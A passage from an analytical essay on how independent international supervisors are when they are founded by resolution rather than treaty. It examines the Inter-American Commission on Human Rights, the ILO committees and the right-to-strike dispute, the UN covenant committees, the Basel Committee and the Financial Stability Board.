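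The true death rate is probably higher than Vabulas and Snidal's 13%, because short-lived failures are the easiest to miss. They started from a yearbook of international organisations, which is unlikely to list a group that met twice and then lapsed. They accept that their data may over-represent established organisations, those with larger memberships and those from developed countries. They also treated an organisation as dead only after ten years without activity, and a five-year limit raises the death rate to 18%. When one informal organisation replaced another, they counted the two as one survivor.

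The survival of some informal organisations still needs explaining, because they lack the employees who have a strong interest in keeping formal ones open. Vabulas and Snidal suggest that informal organisations last because states can easily turn them to new purposes. For example, France, Germany and Poland set up the Weimar Triangle in 1991 to help political reconciliation, and ten years later were using it to support Poland's entry into the European Union. Another possible explanation is that informal organisations cost so little that nobody needs to close them.

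Survival rates for informal organisations also have a selection problem. Roger's results suggest that states avoid informality where members are tempted to cheat, so many informal organisations may survive because they were never asked to do anything that a government would resent. A supervisor that publishes unwelcome findings would find it harder to survive than a yearly meeting of ministers, and the average survival rate is a poor guide to its chances.

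Research on why international organisations close has looked at formal ones. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's later study, *What Kills International Organizations?*, identifies external shocks as a leading factor. Size seems to protect organisations, since *The Death of Major International Organizations* counts only 21 deaths of major organisations since 1815. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that the risk of death rises with the share of members that leave, but that organisations tend to survive the departure of a dominant regional power. Many of those powers later return, often after reforms.

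That last finding suggests that a body can survive after its strongest member turns against it. But the sample includes only organisations with a formal agreement and an independent secretariat. A body with neither may be less able to survive until the powerful member returns.

An organisation's survival does not show that it is active. Julia Gray studied formal economic organisations and found that only about half were functioning. The others were either dead or "zombies", which still existed but made little or no progress on their tasks. She argues that organisations stay active when they can attract capable staff and give them freedom in how they work. Her findings do not cover informal organisations without staff, but they are a reason to be careful with Vabulas and Snidal's survival figures, because an organisation that met once in ten years and achieved nothing would count as alive.

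### Independence, performance and the missing supervisors

The survival figures don't measure independence. Haftel and Thompson built an index of independence that scores an organisation's decision-making rules, bureaucracy and procedure for settling disputes. They applied it to regional economic arrangements, most of them founded by treaty. Like Gilardi's index of national regulators, it measures only formal independence.

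Ranjit Lall found that international organisations with more autonomy from states in practice performed better, measuring performance partly through donor governments' evaluations. Formal rules did not guarantee this autonomy. It came from alliances with outside partners, such as non-governmental organisations, and from technically complex work that governments found hard to direct. If Lall is right, a supervisor would benefit from having allies who would object to government interference and expertise that its members lack.

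Lall's evidence is more relevant to oversight without a treaty than most, because donors also evaluate agencies that the UN founded by resolution, such as UNICEF. But it does not cover informal clubs of states or networks of regulators. Causation may also run the other way, since governments may leave an organisation alone because it is performing well. And donors mainly judged organisations that deliver aid or technical help. A government receiving vaccines usually wants the agency to succeed, but a government under inspection may not.

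Bodies founded by resolution are missing from most of the other data. The Correlates of War dataset and Roger's companion to it count only bodies created by states, not those created by other organisations, so both omit the UN Environment Programme. Roger and Rowan note that some scholars think organisations created by other organisations make up the vast majority of those now active. Vabulas and Snidal exclude bodies with secretariats, which also rules out most of these organisations because they usually draw on their parent organisation's staff.

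The datasets also do not identify which organisations are supervisors. Vabulas and Snidal classify organisations by subject, such as security or economics, and do not record whether an organisation monitors anyone. Roger's measure of the scope for cheating takes account of what organisations do, but it puts those that set rules in the same category as those that manage conflicts. Vabulas and Snidal observe that states mainly use informal organisations for deliberation, consensus-building and coordination, so supervisors are probably rare among them. Nobody can yet tell from these data whether a supervisor founded without a treaty is likely to last as long or be as independent as one with a treaty.

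## Human rights and labour supervisors founded by resolution

Counts of international organisations leave out most supervisors, so the evidence on them has to come from the histories of individual bodies. Some of the oldest supervisors deal with labour and human rights. The International Labour Organization (ILO) set up its Committee of Experts in 1926 and its Committee on Freedom of Association in 1951. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights dates from 1959 and the UN's Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights from 1985. All four still review governments, and the first three came to do considerably more than their founding documents set out.

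### The Inter-American Commission before its treaty

The Organization of American States (OAS), the regional organisation of the Americas, has a treaty, its Charter, as its constitution. In August 1959 the foreign ministers of its members met in Santiago, Chile, and resolved to create a commission of seven people, elected as individuals, to further respect for human rights. The Commission's own histories give different numbers for that resolution. *Origin and Legal Bases of the IACHR*, from the 1990s, calls it Resolution VI, but *Origin, Structure and Competence of the Commission*, in the report for 1976, and *Origin, Structure, and Competence of the Commission*, in the report for 1978, give the number as VIII. VIII is almost certainly right, because the two histories that use it also quote the resolution's operative text.

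The ministers left the details to the Council of the OAS, which was made up of government representatives and adopted a statute in May 1960. The statute only allowed the Commission to raise awareness, write studies, advise the OAS, urge governments to send information and make recommendations to member states "in general". No clause allowed it to take up a complaint from a victim. The rights it was to promote came from the American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man, a 1948 text that governments had not meant to be binding.

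People sent complaints to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights even though it had no power to rule on them. The Commission accepted this limit but used the complaints as information about conditions in a country. It also interpreted its power to make recommendations to member states as a power to address a single state, and in the early 1960s it reported on Cuba, Haiti and the Dominican Republic. Another clause allowed it to move its meetings to any American state whose government consented. The Commission used this clause as a basis for inspections, beginning with a visit to the Dominican Republic in 1961.

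The governments then approved much of this at a special conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1965. They praised the Commission's "valuable service" and, in Resolution XXII, authorised it to examine complaints, question any American government and make recommendations. They also asked it to report every year and to check first that complainants had tried their domestic courts. Governments may have been so accommodating partly because the early targets, Cuba and the Dominican Republic, had little support from their neighbours at the time, and governments that never expected a visit had little reason to object.

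The Commission went further when it rewrote its own procedural rules to fit the new powers. Under the revised rules, a government had 180 days to answer a complaint, and the Commission could extend this deadline for good reason. If the government did not answer, the Commission presumed that the alleged events had happened, which Resolution XXII does not provide for. Every supervisor without powers of compulsion has the problem that a government can defeat an inquiry by ignoring it. The presumption addressed this problem, though the Commission still could not force a government to reply.

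Under the same rules, the Commission sent its findings and recommendations to the government and allowed a reasonable time for a response. If the government did not act, the Commission could raise the case in its annual report to the OAS General Assembly. If the Assembly made no observations and the government still had not acted, the Commission could publish its full report without the government's consent.

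The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights gained a treaty basis in two steps. In February 1967 the OAS member states signed the Protocol of Buenos Aires, which amended the OAS Charter, and all of them later ratified it. According to the Commission's report for 1980–81, the Protocol made the Commission a principal organ of the OAS and gave it the task of monitoring human rights until a separate convention took effect. From then on, abolishing the Commission would have required amending the Charter. The separate treaty, the American Convention on Human Rights, followed in 1969. It took effect only in July 1978, almost eighteen years after the Commission began work, when Grenada became the eleventh state to ratify it.

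The Commission kept its old powers after the change. The OAS's *Statute of the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights*, which the General Assembly approved in October 1979, applies the Convention to the states that have joined it and the 1948 Declaration to the other member states. For states outside the Convention, it repeats the powers of Resolution XXII almost word for word. The United States has never ratified the Convention, so the Commission still examines complaints against it under rules that began in a resolution. For states inside the Convention, the Convention added access to the new Inter-American Court of Human Rights and diplomatic immunity for the Commission's members. It did not give the Commission a right of entry, so on-site visits still need the government's consent or invitation, as they did in 1961.

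### The Commission's money and its executive secretary

The 1979 Statute protects the Commission's seven members fairly well. The General Assembly elects them by secret ballot for four years, and they can be re-elected once. The Assembly can remove a member for serious misconduct or a conflict of interest only if at least five members of the Commission vote to refer the case. For a conflict of interest, two-thirds of the OAS's member states must then agree.

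The staff have much weaker protection. They belong to the OAS General Secretariat, headed by the Secretary General, who also presents the Commission's budget to the Assembly. He appoints the Commission's executive secretary "in consultation with the Commission". To remove that official, he must consult the Commission again and explain his reasons to its members, but he does not need their agreement.

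The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights was short of money for years before the Convention took effect. In its report for 1976, it said that complaints kept increasing while its staff and resources had stayed the same for several years. That October the OAS accepted a special contribution of $102,000 for the Commission's work from the United States, a state that the Commission supervised. The Assembly then raised the Commission's regular two-year budget by about 160%, to roughly $1.7 million for 1978 and 1979. The increase paid for five more lawyers, a documentation centre, a computer system for cases and the cost of visits. It implies that the budget for the previous two years was only about $670,000, so the American contribution was equal to about 15% of that budget.

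In May 2016 the Commission announced that it had no money to renew the contracts of about 40% of its staff, which would expire at the end of July. It suspended its visits and two planned sessions. The shortage arose without any government voting for a cut, because the regular budget had never kept up with the Commission's work and the voluntary donations that filled the gap had fallen short. Emergency contributions ended the crisis within a few months, and in 2017 the General Assembly agreed to double the Commission's share of the regular budget over three years. The increase suggests that most governments did not want the Commission to run out of money, but they agreed to it only after the Commission had come close to losing those staff.

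The later dispute was over who controlled the appointment of the executive secretary. Paulo Abrão, a Brazilian lawyer, had held the post since 2016, and in January 2020 the commissioners voted unanimously to give him a second four-year term. In August, as his first term ran out, Secretary General Luis Almagro refused to reappoint him. Almagro said he had a duty to the employees and cited a confidential report by the OAS ombudsperson containing dozens of staff complaints, which were still untested allegations. The Commission replied that he had disregarded its unanimous decision and violated its autonomy. It wanted any complaints investigated through the proper channels, separately from the renewal.

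Each side could cite a rule. The Statute has the Secretary General make the appointment and requires him only to consult the Commission. The Commission's own rules of procedure have it choose the candidate and propose a four-year term that can be renewed once. Those rules must accord with the Statute, so Almagro had the stronger textual argument about who appoints. The Statute also requires the Secretary General to consult the Commission before removing an executive secretary, but it does not mention renewal. If refusing a second term does not count as removal, he can replace an executive secretary at the end of a term without consulting the Commission.

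Almagro prevailed, and Abrão left even though he was the Commission's choice. The Commission kept its influence over the choice of a successor. It held a new competition, and Tania Reneaum Panszi of Mexico took over in June 2021.

By 2020 the Commission had been based on a treaty for half a century, but this did not prevent the clash, because the American Convention leaves the Commission's staff inside the General Secretariat. The General Assembly could have dealt with the problem by amending the Statute, for instance to require the Commission's agreement to any appointment, renewal or dismissal, and to send allegations of misconduct to an outside investigator. It could make these changes without a treaty if governments wanted the executive secretary to be harder to remove.

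### The Committee on Freedom of Association

The ILO, founded in 1919 and now with 187 member states, gives employers and workers seats beside governments. Its executive organ, the Governing Body, has 28 regular members from governments, 14 from employers and 14 from workers. In 1950 the Governing Body set up a Fact-Finding and Conciliation Commission to investigate alleged violations of trade union rights. The Commission generally needed the consent of the government concerned. In 1951 the Governing Body created the Committee on Freedom of Association to screen the complaints, but the Committee soon did most of the work itself, as the International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) records. The ILO now keeps the Commission for allegations of serious violations.

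The Committee has 18 members, six each from the government, employer and worker groups of the Governing Body. They serve as individuals. When an employers' or workers' organisation files a complaint, the Committee decides whether the law or practice in question respects freedom of association. If it finds a violation, it sends recommendations to the Governing Body. Once the Governing Body approves them, it can ask the government to report on what it has done.

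The Committee can examine complaints even against states that have not ratified the ILO's conventions on trade unions. It bases this authority on the ILO's constitution, a treaty that every member has accepted. The constitution's preamble and the Declaration of Philadelphia, which forms part of the constitution, both recognise the principle of freedom of association. On this argument, a state accepts the principle by joining the ILO, and the Committee only needs to ask whether the state has respected it. In 1952 the Committee could therefore call the right to strike an essential part of trade union rights without saying whether any convention on freedom of association protected it. It did not link the right to the main convention, No. 87 of 1948, until 1977.

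The Committee can only make recommendations, which create no treaty obligation. This limit answers the fair objection that a phrase in a preamble is a thin basis for detailed rules about strikes and union elections. Even so, a government that declined to ratify Convention No. 87 may find the Committee holding it to much the same standard. In 1991, for example, the Committee considered a complaint from the American trade union federation, the AFL-CIO, about employers who permanently replaced strikers. It found that a worker who could lose a job this way did not really enjoy the right to strike. The United States, which has not ratified Convention No. 87, did not change its law.

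The Committee's Case No. 28 dates from July 1951, and Case No. 3271, a complaint against Cuba, dates from December 2016. If the numbers run in sequence, organisations lodged about 3,240 complaints in those 65 years, or roughly 50 a year. The pace increased over time. The Committee had reached Case No. 834 by 1977, and it added about 1,300 cases between 1998 and 2016. Complainants evidently think the procedure is worth using, but the number of complaints does not show how many governments followed the Committee's recommendations.

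The Committee looks badly designed by the usual test of independence, because its members come from the organ that receives their findings and a third of them come from governments, which are the parties under review. It relies instead on a balance between governments, employers and workers, whose interests are opposed. If all three agree that a government has violated trade union rights, the finding is hard to dismiss as the work of one side. The weakness is that the system depends on employers and workers continuing to cooperate, and in another part of the ILO they stopped doing so.

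### The employers' revolt and the right to strike

The Governing Body appoints the 20 members of the Committee of Experts as individuals. They read the reports that governments must submit on the conventions they have ratified, together with comments from unions and employers. They publish "observations" on serious failures and send "direct requests" on technical matters or missing information. The Conference Committee on the Application of Standards, made up of delegates from governments, employers and workers, then selects some of the serious cases for public discussion at the ILO's annual conference.

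| Question | Committee on Freedom of Association | Committee of Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its members? | The Governing Body, from its own three groups | The Governing Body, as individual experts |
| Who pays? | The ILO, mainly from its members' dues | The ILO, mainly from its members' dues |
| Who employs the staff? | The International Labour Office, the ILO's secretariat | The International Labour Office |
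| Who controls information and publication? | Unions and employers start cases, and recommendations need the Governing Body's approval | Governments report, unions and employers add comments, and the Experts publish their own findings |
| Who can change the mandate? | The Governing Body | The ILO's governing organs |

Convention No. 87 does not mention strikes, and the Experts took several decades to conclude that it protects the right to strike. In 1959 they thought that a ban on strikes might conflict with the Convention. By 1973 they called a general ban a considerable restriction on unions, and in 1983 they considered it incompatible with freedom of association. In 1992 they concluded that a union's right to organise its activities includes striking. Since 1971 five ILO commissions of inquiry, on countries including Greece and Myanmar, have also found that the Convention protects the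 right to strike.

The employers' delegates began to challenge this reading in 1989. At the 2012 conference they refused to discuss any case involving Convention No. 87 or the right to strike, and called the Experts' comments on the subject illegitimate. Employers and workers could not agree on a list of cases, so the Conference Committee examined no violations of any convention that year. In 2013 the employers demanded that the Experts state in their reports that their views were neither authoritative nor binding. The Conference Committee resumed its work on other subjects but has since left the right to strike out of its conclusions on Convention No. 87.

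The rules of the Committee of Experts had not changed in the meantime, but one of the groups whose cooperation the system needed had changed its position. This makes the case a useful test of formal independence, which protected what the Experts wrote but did not guarantee that others would use it. The Experts kept publishing their interpretation, and some governments kept responding to it. In 2022, for instance, they asked Kiribati to amend its strike law, and Kiribati replied that it had done so. But the employers had something close to a veto in the committee that discussed such findings, and they were able to stop the public discussion that gave the findings political weight.

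On substance, the employers said they accepted the right to strike in principle but wanted the ILO's three groups to negotiate its limits. The International Organisation of Employers said in *Employers Persist in Advocating for Social Dialogue* that the proper place for this was the International Labour Conference, which could adopt a new standard. This is a serious objection to supervision by experts, because if supervisors can read a new right into an old text, governments and firms face rules that nobody negotiated. The workers replied that freedom of association means little if a union cannot strike. Their lawyer called strikes a "vital tool" for improving working conditions (Mishra 2025, *In landmark labour case, UN World Court weighs in*).

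In July 2023 the workers asked the Governing Body to refer the dispute to the International Court of Justice, and 36 governments supported the request (ILO, 2023). The ILO's constitution provides for the Court to decide disputes over ILO conventions. The employers had relied on that provision in 2013 to deny that the Experts could interpret anything, but they now opposed going to the Court. In their original draft, the workers also asked whether the Experts were competent to derive a right to strike from the Convention and to define its limits. The resolution that the Governing Body adopted in November 2023 did not include that question.

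In its advisory opinion of 21 May 2026, the Court held by ten votes to four that Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike. The judges started with the text, which gives workers' organisations the right to organise their activities and defines such organisations by their purpose of furthering and defending workers' interests. They concluded that the ordinary meaning of the words covers strikes, because a strike is an activity with that purpose.

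The judges then asked whether governments had agreed on this reading through their later conduct. Most had accepted the supervisors' view, but several had objected, and under the law of treaties a few clear objections are enough to rule out such an agreement. The supervisors' statements could not replace the agreement of states. The judges found further support in the two main UN human rights covenants, one of which expressly protects strikes.

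In the most important passage for the supervisors, the judges gave their views "great weight", the standard the Court had set in 2010 for the views of the UN's Human Rights Committee, an independent body created by treaty. They applied it to the ILO's supervisors, including the Committee on Freedom of Association, although that committee's members come from governments, employers and workers. The judges acknowledged that the ILO bodies differ from the Human Rights Committee but thought their similar function mattered more. They also repeated that the Court does not have to follow a supervisor's interpretation. A body founded by resolution can thus gain legal influence through decades of consistent work, even if its founders gave it no power to issue binding interpretations.

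Some evidence supported the dissenters. In 1948 the International Labour Office noted that several governments thought the proposed convention was about freedom of association, not the right to strike, and said they appeared to be right. The majority found the drafting history inconclusive because the governments had been answering a question about strikes by public officials. According to the Orlando Advocate's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court*, Judge Peter Tomka thought the majority had stretched the Convention beyond what states had agreed, and Judge Xue Hanqin called the opinion human rights advocacy.

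UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* (2026) reports that the Court did not define the scope of the right. The judges also declined to restore the deleted question about the Experts' competence. Employers can therefore accept the opinion and still deny that the Experts may decide, for example, which public services a government can exempt from strikes. Advisory opinions don't normally bind anyone, including the Convention's 158 parties, though a labour lawyer in the Los Angeles Times' *United Nations' top court says right to strike is protected* (2026) expected this one to help unions in court.

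The International Trade Union Confederation expects the ILO to fully resume supervising the right to strike, according to STTK's *ITUC welcomes ICJ confirmation that the right to strike is protected* (2026). Wolters Kluwer's July legal commentary, *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), calls the ICJ's opinion a turning point but probably not the end of the argument. The ILO's Governing Body was due to consider its response in November 2026.

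That month the ILO also urgently needed money. The United States, traditionally its top contributor, had withheld payments, and the ILO had warned that it might have to cut staff, The Straits Times' *UN labour agency chief Houngbo wins second term* reports. The ILO had appointed an American official as its deputy head in April but later withdrew the appointment because of the late payments. The same secretariat serves both labour committees, so a government that has never ratified Convention No. 87 can weaken its supervision by withholding money, without challenging any finding. The ILO's treaty basis and compulsory dues have not prevented this.

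### The two covenant committees

Two UN human rights committees allow a closer comparison between a supervisor created by treaty and one founded by resolution. In 1966 the General Assembly adopted the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. The two treaties have nearly the same membership, with 175 and 173 states. The civil and political covenant created the Human Rights Committee. The economic and social covenant created no expert committee and left supervision to the UN's Economic and Social Council, an organ of 54 governments. The Council first used a working group of government representatives, then replaced it through resolution 1985/17 with the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights.

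Both committees have 18 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for renewable four-year terms. They review reports from states and publish conclusions. Their answers to the five questions about independence are largely the same:

| Question | Human Rights Committee | Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its members? | The states that have joined the covenant | The Economic and Social Council, from candidates whom those states nominate |
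| Who pays? | The UN, through the General Assembly's budget | The UN, through the General Assembly's budget |
| Who employs the staff? | The UN Secretariat | The UN Secretariat |
| Who controls information and publication? | States submit reports, and the committee publishes its own conclusions | States submit reports, and the committee publishes its own conclusions |
| Who can end or change the mandate? | The states in the covenant, by amending it | The Economic and Social Council, by a new resolution |

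The different electorates could matter. A government that has not joined the economic and social covenant can still help choose the covenant's supervisors if it sits on the Council, as the United States often has. The Human Rights Committee is elected by exactly the governments it reviews. Under both arrangements, then, supervised governments help choose their supervisors. Members of both committees can also be re-elected, which gives them a reason not to offend governments.

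Having a treaty brings no visible advantage in staff. Resolution 1985/17 has a clause on staff and facilities similar to the one in the civil and political covenant, as the Geneva Academy points out. The same UN division, later the Centre for Human Rights, served both committees until the Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights took over. Its officials work for the Secretary-General, whatever the legal basis of the committee they assist. The Geneva Academy found that even the treaty clauses do not make clear what support the Secretary-General must give or how much of the task he can delegate to the High Commissioner.

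Funding follows the same pattern. The General Assembly's budget committee decides how many days each committee meets, and so in effect decides its budget. The civil and political covenant provides for paying members of the Human Rights Committee on terms the Assembly decides, but in practice they work unpaid, like the members of the other committee. A treaty clause that leaves the amount to a political organ gives little protection. The states party to each covenant could in theory demand better support at their own meetings, but the Geneva Academy notes that parties to the human rights treaties have used these meetings only for elections.

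The clearest difference is in legal security. The Economic and Social Council can change or abolish its committee, whereas the states in the civil and political covenant would have to amend the treaty to do the same to theirs. This difference led the UN's Human Rights Council to begin a process in 2007 to put the economic and social committee on the same legal footing as the others. The process failed, and the committee still operates under the 1985 resolution. Its views seem to have lost little authority. In its opinion on the right to strike, the International Court of Justice quoted a joint statement that the two committees issued in 2019, and did not treat either committee as less authoritative.

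The comparison weakens the claim that a treaty by itself produces a more independent supervisor. One pair is too few to show how much a treaty matters, particularly since the 1985 drafters copied much of the Human Rights Committee's design and both committees depend on the same secretariat and budget. The economic and social committee did need a treaty to gain the power to hear individuals' complaints against states. It gained that power only in 2013, after enough states had ratified a protocol of its own, whereas the Human Rights Committee has had it since 1976 under an optional protocol that states ratify separately.

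## The Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board

The experts on the two covenant committees do not work for the governments they judge. Officials on the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, by contrast, agree standards, help turn them into binding rules at home and then grade one another on the result.

### From a failed bank to a world standard

In June 1974 the West German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, which had lost heavily on currency trading. Other banks had paid it marks that day and were still waiting for the dollars it owed them in return, so the failure hit banks abroad. At the end of the year the central bank governors of the Group of Ten rich economies founded a committee on banking regulation, according to the BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*. The economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote a history of the Committee's early years, found that the governors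 worried mainly about turmoil in currency markets and whether capital would keep flowing between countries. The BIS's announcement of February 1975 described a group of experts under George Blunden of the Bank of England, whose task was to assist the governors.

The Committee became a rule-maker over the next thirteen years, largely because of competition between banks. A bank's capital is, roughly, its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. A regulator that requires more capital makes its own banks safer but puts them at a disadvantage against foreign rivals, so each regulator had a reason to want the others to raise their requirements too. In January 1987 the United States and the United Kingdom announced a joint capital standard. This put pressure on other governments, because American and British regulators might apply the standard to foreign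 banks in New York and London. In July 1988 the Committee agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted for risk, by the end of 1992. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the standard, most of which had no seat on the Committee.

Under the Basel Committee's *Charter*, members commit to put its standards into their domestic rules by an agreed deadline and to let other members review the result. The standards are minimums, so a country may set stricter rules. A country that cannot adopt a standard word for word should match its substance as closely as possible. The Committee cannot fine a bank or a government, and it has no blacklist like the one the Financial Action Task Force uses against money laundering.

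### Where a capital rule becomes binding

After the financial crisis of 2008, the Committee wrote a tougher set of standards, Basel III, and published the first version in December 2010. It requires a bank's common equity, the highest-quality form of capital, to be at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets. A €100 loan with a risk weight of 50% counts as €50 of these assets.

This rule was not legally binding in 2010. The European Parliament and the EU's member governments made it law through Article 92 of the Capital Requirements Regulation, which they adopted in 2013 and which took effect in January 2014. EU regulations apply to banks directly. National authorities could still set the minimum as low as 4% during 2014, but from January 2015 any EU bank with less than 4.5% was breaking the law.

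The European Central Bank has supervised the euro area's largest banks since November 2014. Under the EU regulation that gave it this job, it can order a bank to hold more capital than the minimum, stop paying dividends or submit a plan for restoring its capital. It can also fine a bank up to 10% of its annual turnover for breaking directly applicable EU rules, and it can withdraw the bank's licence. A bank can challenge these decisions in the EU's courts, but it could use the Basel text there only as background to the law.

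American regulators can turn a Basel standard into binding law in fewer steps than the EU can. Congress has already given the Federal Reserve and two other agencies the power to set capital requirements, and all three have seats on the Committee, so the officials who negotiate the standard can also write the rule. In the EU, the standard has to pass through a legislature, which can change it and has done so.

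### Grades from fellow regulators

The Committee began checking its members' rules in 2012 through its Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme. The authorities under review first compare their own rules with the Basel text. A team of officials from other member countries then examines the differences, questions the authorities and uses data from banks to estimate how much each difference matters. It grades each part of the rules, and the rules as a whole, as compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. The Committee publishes the report. Countries can correct their rules during the review, and many have done so to get a better grade.

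In December 2014 the Committee graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant" overall. It found eight of the fourteen parts it examined compliant and four largely compliant. It graded the rules on banks' own models for credit risk materially non-compliant, partly because the EU had lowered the capital charge for loans to small businesses. The rules on counterparty risk, the risk that the other side of a contract fails to pay, got the lowest grade. Basel III requires banks to hold capital against the chance that a derivative loses value because the customer's finances worsen, but EU law exempted many derivatives with companies, pension funds and governments.

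The Committee publicly gave the EU a bad grade, even though nine EU countries were members at the time. The EU still kept both the exemption for derivatives and the discount for small businesses when it adopted its version of the later Basel reforms in 2024.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which tracks the reforms for the Group of Twenty, still reports the old grades. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists all member jurisdictions as having implemented the 2013 capital rules. Reviewers graded the rules compliant or largely compliant in eighteen jurisdictions and materially non-compliant in six. The six are almost certainly France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom, since these were the FSB's EU members in 2014 and a single EU report covered them all. For later rules, on large loans to a single borrower and on stable funding, the FSB lists no grade below largely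 compliant.

These reviews mostly compare texts. A country can get the top grade for its rules and still have supervisors who fail to enforce them.

### The slow adoption of the final rules

The Committee agreed on the last large part of Basel III in December 2017. Its best-known element, the output floor, limits how far banks can lower their capital requirements by using their own risk models. A bank's risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of what the Committee's standard method would give. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's model gives €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. Members were supposed to begin applying the reforms in January 2022, a date later moved to January 2023 because of the pandemic.

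In March 2026, about 75% of member jurisdictions had implemented the outstanding Basel III standards or would do so shortly, according to the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026). This figure is hard to use because "shortly" is vague and because it gives the United States the same weight as Luxembourg. The FSB found that most of its members had final rules for credit risk, operational risk and the output floor, but large gaps remained in the rules for trading losses.

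The United States is the most important latecomer. In July 2023 its banking agencies proposed rules that, by their own estimate, would have raised common equity requirements for large banking groups by about 16%. The proposal went well beyond the Basel text in places. It failed because Congress, the banks and some Federal Reserve governors opposed it, as Mondaq's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms To Capital Requirements* (2026) explains. On 19 March 2026 the agencies issued more than 1,500 pages of new proposals, which only one Federal Reserve governor voted against. The new version would be compulsory mainly for the largest banks, whereas the 2023 version covered every bank with at least $100 billion in assets, according to Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026). Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* (2026) reports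 that it would also lower requirements, by up to an estimated 4.8% for the largest banks and 7.8% for community banks. At the start of December the Federal Reserve was still preparing to adopt final rules, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

Lower requirements may still meet the Basel standard, because the 2023 proposal was stricter than the standard and American banks may have started from a higher level. A peer review of the final text would have to settle whether it meets the minimum.

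The EU began applying most of the reforms in January 2025. But the European Commission postponed the part on trading losses to January 2026 and then, in June 2025, to January 2027. In January 2025 the British regulator also moved its start date to January 2027, and it later proposed another year's delay for banks that use their own models for trading risk. It cited competitiveness and uncertainty about American plans. The Commission was also concerned about competition with American banks. The fear of being undercut had helped produce the 1988 agreement, when the United States was pushing for a common rule, but it encouraged delay once the United States held back.

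The Committee's lack of legal force, its consensus rule and its peer reviews stayed much the same between the capital rules of 2013, which every FSB member adopted, and the later reforms. The changes were mostly outside the Committee, as memories of the crisis faded and banks lobbied harder against further increases in capital requirements. The comparison is imperfect because the later reforms were also technically difficult and some members had fought over them in Basel. Still, it favours the view that powerful members' interests decide how far they follow a supervisor.

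### The Financial Stability Board and its host

The Basel Committee deals only with banks, while the FSB covers the whole financial system. The FSB's 70 member institutions include finance ministries, market regulators, the International Monetary Fund and the Basel Committee. The FSB identifies risks, makes recommendations and monitors what its members do about them. Members must undergo peer reviews. According to Reuters' *Global watchdog urges authorities to close gaps in emergency funding for failing banks*, one of these reviews, in October 2026, found that fewer than half of jurisdictions had emergency funding for failing banks that was clearly defined, large enough and quick to use.

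The FSB existed for almost four years before it became a legal person, as a Swiss association, on 28 January 2013. In a 2018 text, it described this incorporation as part of a "gradual approach" to becoming an institution. The legal form changed little about its work. The FSB has no employees of its own and no assets, so anyone who sued it successfully would have almost nothing to collect.

The two bodies answer the five questions about independence in similar ways:

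| Question | Basel Committee | Financial Stability Board |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the chair and chief official? | A group of central bank governors and heads of supervision picks one of its own as chair, and the chair selects the secretary general | The plenary picks one of its own as chair and appoints the secretary general |
| Who pays? | Bank for International Settlements | Bank for International Settlements, for about 98% of recorded costs |
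| Who employs the staff? | Mostly member authorities, which lend them | Almost entirely the Bank for International Settlements |
| Who controls information and publication? | Members supply the information and decide by consensus | Members supply the information and adopt reports by consensus |
| Who can change the mandate? | The governors and heads of supervision | The plenary, by consensus |

In the year to March 2026, the Bank for International Settlements contributed 14.9 million of the FSB's 15.2 million Swiss francs, according to the FSB's *Annual Financial Report* (2026). The bank also provided free offices and computer services. The funding agreement runs for five-year terms and renews automatically unless one side gives a year's notice. The current term ends in January 2028.

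The Bank for International Settlements funds both bodies from the income it earns on services to central banks, so no parliament votes on the money and the United States has no annual payment to withhold. This protects them against a single hostile government better than the ILO's compulsory dues protect its labour committees. But central banks own the bank, and many of them are also members of the bodies it funds. If they lost patience with those bodies, they could act together to end the funding.

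The staff of both bodies also depend on member authorities. Most of the Basel secretariat's professionals are on temporary loan and can expect to return to an authority whose rules the Committee reviews. The FSB's staff of about 38 also come mainly from member institutions, but nearly all have contracts with the Bank for International Settlements and very few are formal secondees. Under the FSB's charter, they owe their duty entirely to the FSB, but this may not be enough to ensure the independence of an official who hopes to return to a finance ministry.

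The chairs are not independent of national authorities. Erik Thedéen, who chairs the Basel Committee, is the governor of Sweden's central bank. Andrew Bailey chairs the FSB without pay while running the Bank of England. Running a central bank gives them the standing to call another governor and complain about a late rule. But it also means that Bailey leads both the body that monitors British reforms and an institution responsible for some of them.

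### A review of the monitoring

In 2025 South Africa, then president of the Group of Twenty, asked the FSB to examine fifteen years of its own monitoring. The FSB chose Randal Quarles, an American who had chaired it from 2018 to 2021, to lead the work. It promised a "balanced and independent review" (FSB, 2025). Quarles no longer held public office, but he was judging a system he had once run. All four people assisting him sat in the FSB's plenary, and one headed the Bank for International Settlements.

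In the interim findings of the FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), Quarles nevertheless described a "concerning trend of delayed or stalled implementation in recent years". Reforms to derivatives markets were largely complete. But despite constant monitoring, Basel III was still not fully in place nearly two decades after the crisis that prompted it, and some countries still lacked the legal powers or money to close a large failing bank in an orderly way.

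According to Quarles, the FSB expects members to comply because it adopts every recommendation by consensus, so each member has agreed to it and the others rely on that member to keep its word. He also accepted that each jurisdiction decides when and how to act. He left the reasons for delay to a later stage, and in March 2026 the FSB said its next task was to find them (FSB 2026). As of June 2026 it had published only the preliminary report, according to the FSB's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms*.

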